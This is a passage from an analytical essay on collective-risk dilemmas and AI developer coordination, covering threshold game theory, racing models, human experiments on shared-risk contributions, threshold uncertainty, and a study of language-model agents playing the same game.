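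Suppose a developer also cares about rank, and values its lead over the average rival w times as much as its own earnings. In the example with three cooperators, a cooperator who defects loses 40 of its own expected earnings. Everyone else loses 50, so its position relative to them improves by 10. It defects only if 10w is more than 40, meaning it values its lead more than four times as much as its earnings. In general, a pivotal cooperator defects when w is greater than r/c − 1.

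Imitation is the extreme case, in which only the lead counts. Developers moderately concerned with rank can still coordinate if the risk is high and the cost is low. With a risk of 16.6%, the Delphi panel's average estimate for competitive dynamics, and a cost of 10%, the limit falls to w = 0.66, and a developer would defect even if it cared somewhat less about its lead than about its earnings. Weak belief in the danger therefore lowers the reward for cooperating and also means that a smaller concern for rank is enough to make a developer defect.

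### One disaster or many

In Santos and Pacheco's model, a group that meets its target is safe whatever happens in other groups. That is reasonable for a regional problem such as a shared fishery. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an early model of the race for AI supremacy, the losses are even more separate because only developers who ignore safety procedures bear the risk. That assumption fits a lawsuit over a defective product, but an AI system that escaped control would also harm the developers who had kept their agreement.

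Dividing developers into small groups makes each agreement more reliable but requires more agreements. This approach loses most of its advantage when one group's disaster affects everyone, because all the agreements must then succeed. If twelve groups each have an independent 3% chance of missing their target, the chance that at least one misses is about 30%.

A shared catastrophe also weakens the incentive to cooperate inside each group. Let s be the probability that no other group causes a catastrophe. A pivotal player's choice matters only if the other groups are safe, so the gain from success falls from rb to srb, and cooperating is worthwhile only if srP is greater than c, where P is the probability of being pivotal. With c = 0.1 and r = 0.5, a player must be pivotal 20% of the time when the other groups are certain to be safe, and 29% of the time when s is 0.7. Cooperation does even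 worse when players imitate those with higher payoffs. If all players survive or perish together, the population is in effect one group, and a defector is always cb ahead of a cooperator, however many groups the population is divided into.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* points to a similar effect on individuals. Growiec and Prettner (2025) describe how a higher existential risk makes people more impatient, so they invest less in reducing it.

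The same distinction limits the best-known application of the model to AI. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) asked when researchers would follow voluntary ethics guidelines. Their model has a population of 100 AI researchers, in groups of 1 to 20 that represent laboratories or university departments. It has five parameters. N, r and c are as before, except that r is the risk that the researchers perceive. The other two are m, the share of their endowment that members would lose in a disaster, and p*, the fraction of members who must cooperate.

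The risk and the size of the loss matter only through their product, rm, so a 10% chance of losing everything has the same effect as a certain loss of 10%. Cooperation does better when rm is high and the cost is low, but a low cost does not guarantee success. LaCroix and Mohseni found the effect of group size perhaps the most surprising. They recommend small, decentralised groups and voluntary participation, which lets people inclined to cooperate find each other.

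They also state that the advantage of cooperating always shrinks as groups grow. The pivotal condition implies only that it tends to shrink, because a group needs a whole number of cooperators. With p* = 0.5, a group of four needs two cooperators and a group of five needs three. If 80% of a large population cooperates, a player is pivotal 10% of the time in the group of four and 15% in the group of five.

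Their explanation of the group-size effect begins with a group of one. A researcher who works alone and cooperates meets the target by herself and so avoids the loss. This makes sense if the loss is a scandal or a withdrawn grant. But if the loss is a worldwide catastrophe, a one-person laboratory with excellent practices could still suffer it because of what others do.

LaCroix and Mohseni also find that cooperation usually succeeds more easily when the required fraction is low, whereas Santos and Pacheco favoured stringent requirements. The two results concern different stages, since a demanding target sustains more cooperation but makes it harder to start, as Wang and colleagues also found. In LaCroix and Mohseni's simulations, a mixture of cooperators and defectors could be stable but so hard to reach that the population was almost never in that state. They therefore advise people drafting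 guidelines to begin with modest proposals. Developers are less free to lower a safety threshold, because an easier target is no use if meeting it leaves the catastrophe possible.

### Whether fewer rivals race more slowly

The number of developers also affects how much each has to gain by racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed, so the technology arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom.

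In the model, a firm can expect to benefit from building the technology if the number of firms is below a critical value. Above that number, firms race even though the expected value of success is negative. Dziuda's explanation, in an article from her university's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always makes the technology arrive sooner, but the effect on risk changes direction at the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make the technology safer because firms spend some of them on safety. A cap on computing power could therefore increase risk in a concentrated industry.

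Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gets a similar result for laboratories that each keep their own computing power as others enter. Each laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole period of development) by at least 5.0 percentage points with two laboratories, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. The required reduction grows because each laboratory accounts for a smaller share of the total danger and has more rivals from whom it could win the commercial prize.

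In Gan's main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. The 75% is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the differences between these figures are more informative than their levels. Going from three laboratories to two lowers the probability by 22 percentage points, but a rule that set the same pace for all three would lower it much further, to 6%.

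In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that risk is highest with two players. This contradicts the later model with the critical number of firms, of which he is also an author. In the earlier model, players choose how many restrictions to put on a technology. Fewer restrictions make it more competitive but may carry it past an unknown threshold, and the risk depends only on the least restrained player. Adding players weakens the incentive to relax restrictions, because a small relaxation is less likely to beat five rivals than one, while the loss to each player is the same however many others die with it.

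In Polborn's example, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. When stronger technology gives a moderate advantage, his formula gives a probability of catastrophe of 6.7% with two players and 3.9% with six. However, the formula ensures only that no player would gain from taking slightly more risk. If all six players took the level of risk it gives, one of them could benefit by increasing its risk by half, which would raise its chance of winning from 17% to about 40%. Ruling out gains from such large increases as well brings the probability with six players to a little over 4%, so extra players still reduce the risk, but by less.

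The disagreement comes from different assumptions about how the dangers combine. If the most reckless developer alone determines the risk, another equally cautious competitor adds no danger of its own. The number of developers matters more if each is a separate source of danger. Gan also tried a version in which every laboratory adds a fixed amount of hazard. Each could then do less research as the number of laboratories grew, but the total risk still rose in every case from one laboratory to five.

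Polborn's result also assumes that newcomers are no more eager to win than the existing players. The most reckless player determines which levels of restraint are stable, so one eager entrant could undo the benefit of having more players. Maximum recklessness is also always an equilibrium in his model, and avoiding it requires more players to trust each other as the field grows.

Competition can make firms hurry or wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage can cause firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar, but that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. A developer that waits for this reason looks cautious, but it is relying on its rivals to take the risk.

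### Who counts as a player

All these results depend on counting the players correctly, and there may be more of them than the handful of leading developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about four months. If only the leading developers agreed to stop at their current level and the others kept their pace, open-weight models would catch up in about four months and could then overtake them.

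The delay could be longer in practice. Followers learn from the leaders' methods and can train on the output of their models, so they might slow down when the leaders did. An average lag may also understate the gap in the abilities most relevant to a catastrophe. But a follower that crossed the safety threshold might have weaker safeguards than the leaders. A six-week pause like Anthropic's fits well within a four-month lead, but a year-long pause would need the followers' consent or some way to hold them back.

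Leaders who expect others to cross the threshold soon also have less reason to stop short of it. The only benefit of their restraint is then the safety work that they can finish before the others arrive and that followers will use. In the model, s falls towards zero after a few months, and no level of risk can make up for that.

Adding the followers to the group can make coordination harder in a different way. In the weakest-link case with c = 0.1, going from six developers to twelve raises the tipping point from 63% to 81% at r = 1 and from 72% to 86% at r = 0.5. A follower may also see the bargain differently from a leader, because a pause that protects the leaders' position would require the follower to give up its chance of catching up.

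Openness could in principle remove the reason to race. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings on capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, each laboratory's research would raise a danger common to all, and they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Gan notes that real laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. Under Gan's assumption about how much timing matters, a four-month lead multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the prize against a given rival by about 1.35, so the leaders would still have a reason to race.

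Open-weight release also makes it difficult to say who counts as a player, because people who aren't frontier developers can download a model and modify it. Most of them lack the resources to advance the frontier, so an agreement on the pace of training need not include them. But if the models they already have could cause a catastrophe, the number of players is no longer small.

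## What people do in threshold experiments

In theory, a group that faces a large shared loss may meet its target or settle into paying nothing. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested what people actually do, and many later experiments copy its rules.

Six students form a group, and each receives €40. The game lasts ten rounds. In every round, each player privately puts €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account, then sees what each of the others paid but not who they are. If the account holds at least €120 after the tenth round, players keep the money they have left. If it holds less, they lose all the money they have left with a probability they knew from the start. An equal split of the target is €20 each, or €2 a round, so reaching it costs the average player half of the €40.

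Milinski and colleagues ran the game with ten groups at each of three levels of risk. The table gives their results and a player's expected earnings.

| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Groups that reached the target | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays | Player pays €20, group falls just short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 | €2 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 | €10 |
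| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 | €18 |

In the 10% treatment, players who care only about their average earnings do better by keeping their money, so the groups that missed the target don't show a failure to cooperate. At 50%, such players are indifferent between reaching the target and paying nothing. Only the 90% treatment tests whether people cooperate when doing so clearly earns them more, and half of the groups in that treatment failed.

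The groups that failed missed the target by a small margin, which is the most expensive way to fail. A player in a group that collects €118 has given up about half of the endowment and still faces the full 90% risk of losing the rest. Each player could have expected to keep twice as much if nobody had paid anything. For AI developers, the equivalent would be a set of pauses and safeguards that requires large sacrifices and still leaves the catastrophe possible.

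### Waiting for somebody else to pay

Distrust alone does not explain the failures when the risk of loss is 90%. Suppose a player can pay either €20 or nothing, and the group is sure to fail without that €20. A player who pays nothing expects to keep €4 on average. A player who pays keeps €20 if the other five contribute their €100, and expects to keep €2 on average if they don't. Paying is the better choice if the others have more than a one-in-nine chance of contributing the €100.

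Paying nothing is tempting because the others might also cover the missing share. A player who is certain that the others will contribute their €100 can pay the remaining €20 and be sure of keeping €20. But paying nothing has a higher expected value if there is more than a 44% chance that the others will cover that €20 too.

In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti repeated the 90% game in pounds with 540 students at the University of Nottingham in early 2023. About 35% of the players paid less than the equal share of £20, but most groups still reached the target because enough of the others paid extra.

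Milinski and Innocenti call the low payers "extortioners" because they leave the other players to choose between covering the gap and losing almost everything. Covering it is usually the better choice. A player who has paid £20 and has £20 left expects to keep only £2 if the group fails, and would gain by paying up to £18 more to prevent that. But the others can cover only so much. If one of the six players pays nothing, the rest must pay £24 each. That rises to £30 if two pay nothing, and to £40, which is all they have, if three do. One group with four low payers succeeded only because the other two players gave £40 and £28.

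Milinski and Innocenti's experiment doesn't establish that low payers are a fixed type that nobody can discipline, although the Max Planck Society's public summary, *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026), describes them that way. The researchers sorted players afterwards by how much they had paid, so somebody who paid £18 counts as an extortioner, and so does somebody who stopped paying once the group was beyond saving. First-round payments predicted a player's total, but the correlation was between 0.53 and 0.61, low enough that players could have changed their behaviour considerably during the game. Players also couldn't talk to the low payers or punish them, so the experiment couldn't show whether either would have worked.

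In 60 of the 90 groups, players also lost money if the group was behind schedule after round 2, 4, 6 or 8. In half of these groups each loss was £1, and in the other half the losses rose from £1 to £16. Payments went up shortly before a possible loss and fell again afterwards. These 60 groups reached the final target about as often as the groups without such losses.

This is some evidence against the hope that smaller AI accidents would push developers into cooperating before a large one. However, the players knew the risk from the beginning, so they learned nothing about it from a loss in round 4. After a real accident, a developer could conclude that catastrophe is more likely than it had thought, and in the models a higher probability of catastrophe makes cooperation more attractive.

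### Unequal players and non-binding pledges

*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) tested the effects of inequality and promises with 240 students in Magdeburg. The students again played in groups of six, with €40 each and a €120 group target, and the risk was set at 50%. A computer made the payments in the first three rounds, and the players chose their own from round 4.

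In the equal groups, the computer moved €2 a round from each player into the account. In the unequal groups, it moved €4 a round from each of three players and nothing from the other three, which left the "poor" with €28 and the "rich" with €40. All groups therefore had €36 in the account when the players took over. In half of the groups, players could also announce before round 4 and again after round 7 how much they intended to pay, but these announcements were not binding.

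Without pledges, five of ten equal groups and two of ten unequal groups reached the target. With pledges, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups did.

Ten groups per treatment is a small sample. If inequality made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap as large as five against two, in that direction, about 17% of the time. The evidence for pledges is somewhat stronger. Across equal and unequal groups, 13 of 20 succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in that direction, about 6% of the time.

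The five successes in the equal groups without pledges are also surprising, because only one group in ten succeeded at the same risk in 2008. A likely reason is that earlier payments had made it worthwhile to finish. By round 4, each player had already paid €6. If each paid another €14, they would keep their remaining €20 for certain, but if everybody stopped paying, each could expect only €17. Safety work that developers have already paid for could help in the same way, by reducing what they still have to spend to reach the threshold.

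In the unequal groups, splitting the remaining cost equally would leave a poor player with €14, the same as their expected payoff if nobody paid any more. A rich player would have €26 rather than an expected €20. The poor therefore had a financial reason to cooperate only if the rich paid more than an equal share of the remaining cost.

In successful groups, rich and poor players had each paid about €20 by the end of the game, counting the computer's payments. In failing groups, the rich had paid €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. The groups already differed in round 4, when rich players paid an average of €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that went on to fail.

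People's ideas of fairness also depended on their position. After the game, 90% of the poor but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should have paid more. Developers can expect a similar disagreement. A developer that has paused on its own is roughly in the position of the poor players, because it has made a sacrifice while its rivals kept their resources. It may not continue the pause unless its rivals soon do more than an equal share of what remains. The rivals may think an equal share from now on is fair.

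Players mostly paid what they had pledged. In the unequal groups, they pledged a total of €32.6 for the last three rounds and paid €31.8. Groups that stayed closer to their pledges were more likely to succeed. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, note that in earlier experiments players paid less than they had pledged when they did not know where the threshold was.

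### Who pays when wealth differs

Richer players can contribute more money than poorer players but a smaller share of what they have. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues ran the 90% game with 324 visitors to a fair in Barcelona, aged 11 to 73. In some groups, each of the six players started with €40. In the others, the players started with €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60.

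Every group reached the target. Players with €60 contributed about €28 (47% of their endowment), while players with €20 contributed about €14 (71%). *When Fairness Is Not Enough: The Disproportionate Contributions of the Poor in a Collective Action Problem*, a later study of the same game, also reports that the poor contributed disproportionately.

If the poorest players in Barcelona kept their €20 and the group failed, they would have €2 left on average, so they were better off contributing most of their money if that made the group succeed. A small AI developer would be in the same position if a catastrophe would destroy its whole business. It would then be willing to sacrifice a lot, but only if it believed that the larger developers would otherwise let the group fail.

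The perfect success rate is harder to explain. In the groups with equal endowments, the rules were almost the same as in 2008, when half of the groups failed. The Barcelona players paid more than €2 a round from the start and stopped once they had secured the target, whereas the 2008 groups were behind schedule until the end. Vicens and colleagues recruited the general public instead of students, and promised to spend a successful group's payments on planting trees. Either difference might have made people more generous, but the experiment did not separate their effects. The 50% success rate at high risk therefore applies to particular groups under particular conditions, and it would be a mistake to use it as an estimate for AI developers.

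### Communication and group size

Groups can benefit from even simple communication. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), Wang, Jusup and colleagues divided 351 students in Kunming into groups of three, seven and eleven. The risk was 50%, and the target was again 20 units per member. In about half of the groups, players could anonymously answer up to five yes/no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to reach the target or were satisfied with progress so far. The rest of their group could see the answers.

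The table puts their success rates beside those of Tavoni and colleagues.

| Experiment | Group | Success without communication | Success with communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavoni and colleagues | Six players, equal | 50% | 70% |
| Tavoni and colleagues | Six players, unequal | 20% | 60% |
| Wang, Jusup and colleagues | Three players | just over 50% | over 90% |
| Wang, Jusup and colleagues | Seven players | over 30% | over 60% |
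| Wang, Jusup and colleagues | Eleven players | about 10% | about 20% |

Groups of eleven, the closest in size to the dozen or so major AI developers, did worst. There were only eight such groups with communication and eight without, so the improvement from 10% to 20% is roughly one additional success. The overall pattern is more reliable, because Wang, Jusup and colleagues found much the same in two replications, one in northern China and one with volunteers from 33 countries.

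Nearly all groups fell behind the required pace at first. Without communication, small shortfalls tended to grow, and players gave up. Players who could communicate kept paying, and the groups that still failed generally missed the target by a small amount. Communication therefore also led some groups to narrowly miss the target when they would otherwise have given up early, which cost their players more. At a 50% risk, even a successful group earns no more on average than a group that pays nothing, so a higher success rate does not necessarily raise earnings. The calculation is different if the catastrophe would also hit people outside the group, because they benefit from success without paying for it.

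Wang, Jusup and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the players into three types. Altruists contributed about 3 units a round on average, cooperators about 2 and free riders less than 1. Messages worked by keeping the altruists and cooperators from getting discouraged, and these players then made up for the early shortfall. Messages did little to change the free riders. If developers respond in the same way, talks among them would be more useful for reassuring those who already want to slow down than for persuading those who don't.

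### The value of paying early

The successful groups in Magdeburg paid more in the first round that they controlled, and the rich players' early payments were especially good predictors of success. Early payments may cause success by persuading others to pay, but the same pattern would appear even if nobody influenced anybody, because a group that happens to contain generous people will both pay early and succeed.

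In Abou Chakra and Traulsen's simulations, successful strategies spread, and players could adjust each payment to their group's total so far. Players who paid late soon outcompeted those who paid an equal share in every round. Groups still reached the target more than 80% of the time when the risk was 90%.

Players benefit from waiting because they can still keep their money if the group turns out to have no chance of reaching the threshold, or pay less if the others turn out to be generous.

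But delaying payment leaves the group less room for error. In the 2008 game, six players who paid nothing for five rounds would have to pay the maximum of €4 in each of the other five, and a single missed payment would make the group miss its target. Abou Chakra and Traulsen's late payers could take this risk because evolution had filled the population with others who would pay on time. People who have just met, or companies that have never gone through such a crisis together, don't have that assurance, and an early payment gives them evidence about each other that a promise to pay later cannot.

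Safety research is also hard to postpone and then complete in a rush. In Abou Chakra and Traulsen's simulations, players paid in the first half of the game if the shared account earned enough interest, because a small early payment could then replace a larger late one. Early safety research might similarly become more valuable over time if later researchers can build on it. But interest also made cooperation in the simulations less stable, because it created an opportunity for new free riders.

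Waiting is even worse when nobody knows the deadline. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (2018) models a game in which the loss can occur in more than one round, and players who act early do better than those who wait. This game is closer to the situation of AI developers, who have no announced final round.

### Language models in the same game

Companies and governments may increasingly use AI agents to advise them or negotiate for them. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models in the 2008 game. In one part of the study, six copies of the same model played together at eleven levels of risk from 0 to 100%, with ten games at each level. Under the best possible play, a player's expected payoff averaged 25.5 units across these levels.

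| Model (developer) | Games in which the group reached the target | Units paid per player at zero risk | Average expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 100% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 100% | 37.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 98% | 20.9 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 70% | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 2% | 18.0 | 10.9 |

Most of the model groups look more cooperative than the human groups, but the models' contributions hardly changed with the risk. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed even when the risk was zero and there was nothing to protect. Grok 4.20 reached the target every time by contributing far more than it needed to. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups gave almost the full amount and still missed the target.

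Huynh and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna, in separate calls, whether paying an equal share or paying nothing would earn more. The models mostly answered correctly, but their payments stayed almost the same either way. When told that only their own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cut their payments to almost nothing when there was no risk, but still paid about 20 units each at a risk of 10%. This could reflect strong risk aversion or a habit of splitting costs equally.

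Paying exactly one's share can fail when a group mixes different models. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents never missed the target, but when a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded. The other five agents paid exactly their share, which left nothing to cover the missing last payment. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents tended to pay slightly more than necessary, so they could still reach the target with a Qwen3-235B agent among them.

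Huynh and colleagues then calculated which model would spread if agents copied those that earned more. In a population of six, which is a single group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B because it paid the least relative to its partners. As a result, groups facing a 90% risk reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if every model was equally likely.

In a population of 30 with randomly drawn groups, selection instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that kept closest to its fair share, at risks of 50% and 90%. This shift appeared in populations as small as seven or eight agents. These results fit the argument that imitation undermines cooperation when everybody belongs to the same group, as is nearly the case for frontier developers.

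These results do not necessarily contradict the earlier simulations by Abou Chakra and Traulsen, in which constant fair sharers lost to players who waited and then made up the difference. None of the five models used that strategy. Huynh and colleagues report that the winner can change if they remove one of the models. They tested only one model per developer, mostly small or inexpensive versions that a company might run in large numbers, and some results varied with the wording of the instructions. It would be premature to predict from this how a frontier model would negotiate over a safety threshold.

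### When some players are certain to cooperate

An agent that always cooperates can give others a reason to do less. In *The art of compensation*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) studied groups of six. Some members were artificial agents with fixed behaviour, and the rest stood in for people and imitated whoever earned more. Cooperating cost 10% of the endowment, and the risk in their main example was 90%.

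If the group needed three cooperators and three agents were certain to cooperate, the other members had no reason to contribute. The group was safe, but the agents bore the whole cost. If the agents never cooperated and the risk was high, the others cooperated more to make up for it.

The intermediate case, where two agents are certain to cooperate and the group needs three cooperators, is more troubling. With the same cost and risk, the condition for being pivotal gives a stable cooperation rate of about 52% among the other four players, compared with 72% in a group without agents. The chance that the group misses its target is about 5% either way, because the others reduce their efforts by just enough to cancel the benefit of two reliable members.

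The effect reverses when nearly everybody must cooperate. In a group that needs five cooperators out of six, cooperation spreads without agents only if about 45% of the players already cooperate. Three reliable agents lower that tipping point to about 6%, and four remove it, because each remaining player's choice is then much more likely to decide whether the group reaches five.

This applies to developers as well as machines. If a company commits to safety whatever its rivals do, it gives them a reason to join when the threshold requires almost everyone, but an excuse to stay out when it requires only a few. A commitment to pause only if a certain number of others do would avoid giving them that excuse.

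Some evidence suggests that real people compensate in this way. Terrucha and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups of three people and three artificial agents succeeded no more often than groups of six people, although the agents had come from successful groups. The people in the mixed groups earned more on average, which suggests that they left some of the cost to the agents.

### From students to developers and states

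The experiments' success rates look too optimistic when applied to AI. A player who free-rides in the laboratory keeps some of its own money, but a developer that races can also take customers and talent from those that pace. Suppose the other five players in the 2008 game have paid a total of €100, and the sixth would receive an extra prize for refusing to pay. In a catastrophe, it would lose the prize along with everything else. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, the prize would have to exceed €160, four times the endowment, to make refusing worthwhile. At a 50% risk, any prize would be enough. A developer that sees a moderate risk and a very large market might therefore defect even when it knows its choice is decisive.

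Laboratory players also know the target, the risk and exactly what everyone has paid. Developers have no agreed measure of a sufficient contribution to safety, and they cannot see most of what their rivals do. A developer that falls short may not know it, and its rivals may not find out in time to make up the difference. Players in the experiments could compensate for free riders because they could see the shortfall and cover it with their own money, but nobody can compensate in this way for a rival that releases a dangerous system.

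Other differences could make coordination easier for AI developers than for the laboratory players. The players had to give up half of their endowment, while a pause might require a developer to give up a much smaller share of what it has at stake. The players were anonymous strangers who would never meet again, whereas developers know each other and can build reputations over years. Developers can also negotiate in detail instead of answering five yes/no questions. Governments can change the payoffs, which no player in these games could do.

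The effect of larger stakes is harder to predict. People might be far more careful with their lives or their companies than with €20. But someone who decides for a company or a state does not bear all the consequences of an error, and may have to answer to shareholders or voters who doubt the danger. Participants in the experiments made decisions about their own money, so the results offer no evidence about how people decide under those conditions.

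The effects of communication and visible early payments are more likely to apply to AI developers than any particular success rate is, because both work by changing what players expect of each other, and developers face the same uncertainty about their rivals. But even with pledges, three or four groups in ten in Magdeburg missed the target, though players knew what it was and gained nothing by racing.

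## When nobody knows where the threshold lies

Besides not knowing where the safety threshold lies, AI developers are unsure how bad a catastrophe would be and how likely one is if they miss the threshold.

Uncertainty about the damage or its probability changes little for players who decide by expected value. Cooperating is worthwhile when rP is greater than c, where r is the risk, P the probability of being pivotal and c the cost. If r is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the result is the same as if it were 0.5. This assumes that the players agree on the average, which experts on AI risk do not. But uncertainty about where the threshold lies affects P, and players who expect others to cooperate have a reason to join them because they might be pivotal.

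Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how uncertainty affects cooperation in groups of students who would all lose money if they missed a target. Groups that knew the target could coordinate, even when the size of the loss was uncertain. When the location of the target was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. Fear of crossing a known threshold had turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, but uncertainty about the threshold's location made it a prisoner's dilemma again.

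Suppose a group of six faces the same numbers as before (an endowment of 100, a cost of 10 and a 50% risk). If all six must cooperate and they know it, a player who expects the other five to cooperate pays 10 to save an expected 50.

Now suppose the players know only that the required number is between one and six, with each number equally likely. If five cooperate, the sixth changes the outcome only if the number is exactly six. The chance of that is one in six, so cooperating saves an expected 8.3 but costs 10. The same is true if two cooperate, since a third changes the outcome only if the number is exactly three. Every player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the others do. When all defect, each expects to keep 50, though each would have kept 90 if all had cooperated.

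Uncertainty about the threshold isn't always harmful, because it also raises P where a known threshold would make it close to zero. If r were 1, cooperating would save an expected 16.7 at a cost of 10, so everybody would cooperate regardless of what the others did, and there would be no tipping point. In this example, the uncertainty does harm when the risk is below 60%. At the Delphi panel's 16.6%, a developer would cooperate only if this cost less than 2.8% of what it had at stake, compared with about 6% if it were known that three cooperators were needed.

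### How narrow the uncertainty must be

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point where cooperation breaks down. They put 500 students into groups of ten and gave each student €11 to spend on chips for the group, plus €20 that the student could lose but not spend. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05, whoever bought it. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, every member lost €15.

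Players first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but the proposals and pledges were not binding. They then bought their chips in a single round, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold.

Cheap chips alone could not take a group past 100, so the result depended on the expensive ones. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range W chips wide, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/W, which is worth €15/W to the buyer. Buying pays only if €15/W is at least €0.95, so W can be at most 15.8. Some treatments used narrower ranges than this and others used wider ones, but the average threshold was always 150.

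| Threshold | Value to the buyer of the reduced risk, per chip | Result in ten groups | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150, known | €15 for the chip that completes the total | 8 avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 were certain to avoid it, and 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None avoided it | 46% |
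| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 1 reduced its risk by 7% | 18% |

Cooperation failed somewhere between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, which matches the calculated limit. The drop from eight full successes to four could be chance, since each treatment had only ten groups, but the sample is also too small to show that a narrow range is harmless.

Students in the treatment with the widest range still had a great deal to gain by cooperating. If all ten group members had bought all their chips, the group would have reached 200 and each member would have finished with €30. If they had all bought only the cheap chips, each would have finished with €20. But if the others bought all their chips, a player who skipped the ten expensive ones would save €10 and lose only €2 on average, with €0.50 of that from lower returns and €1.50 from a 10% higher chance of catastrophe. Most players in this treatment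 bought either no chips or ten, and only two of the 100 bought all twenty.

On the safe side of the line, players mainly proposed what was best for the group and pledged what they intended to pay. On the other side, they mostly used their proposals and pledges to get others to contribute. A developer's public commitment to caution is thus weaker evidence of its plans when nobody knows how much caution is enough.

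The limit of 15.8 chips is specific to the experiment, but the reasoning applies to a pause. Suppose that missing the threshold means a 50% chance of losing everything, and that a developer loses 2% of what it has for each month it pauses. If the developers' pauses add up, an extra month is worthwhile only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than 25 developer-months (0.5 divided by 0.02), or about four months each for six developers.

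The limit is higher in the weakest-link case. If the shortest pause sets the level, a developer that resumes one month early reduces the whole group's restraint by a month. The range can then be as wide as 25 months for each developer. Barrett and Dannenberg counted the sum of everyone's chips, so their results may be too pessimistic for dangers that a single careless developer could create.

Hurlstone and colleagues note that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. Research that narrows the range of possible thresholds could restore cooperation, but Barrett and Dannenberg warn against relying on early signs of a tipping point. Such signs can be false or may not appear, and a group that waits for them may have little time left to act.

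### Paying to find out

The students knew the range of possible thresholds and that every value in it was equally likely. Developers know neither, and the effect on cooperation may be worse. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, describe the harm from threshold uncertainty as particularly severe when players don't know the probabilities.

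Their own model lets players pay a fee to learn how many cooperators the group needs. Of the four types of player, one always cooperates and one always defects, and neither buys the information. The other two types buy it. One of them cooperates if the group needs at least four cooperators, and the other cooperates if it needs fewer.

Information is worth buying only if it changes what the buyer does. In the example of six players with an unknown requirement, suppose two others cooperate. At a risk of 50%, an uninformed player defects. An informed player cooperates if the requirement is three, and gains 40 (the 50 it saves minus the cost of 10). The requirement is three one time in six, so the information is worth about 6.7.

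At a risk of 100%, an uninformed player would cooperate anyway. An informed player can keep its 10 in the five cases out of six where its contribution makes no difference, so the information is worth about 8.3. The same information therefore increases contributions at one level of risk and reduces them at another. Fernández Domingos and colleagues prove that the information is never worth more than the cost of cooperating.

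In the simulations, groups succeeded more often when information was cheaper. Cooperation also took hold at a lower level of risk when one member's information reached the whole group. Above that level, players who bought information earned more on average than those who waited for someone else to buy it, even though only the buyers paid the fee.

Passing information along a network also raised success, even when the relays were noisy. False information lowered it, especially when it came from the best-connected players. Buyers limited its spread because they had seen the true value themselves. This is a reason to have several organisations that can test AI models independently. If they all relied on one leading developer's assurance that the threshold was far away, a mistake or a lie would spread to everyone.

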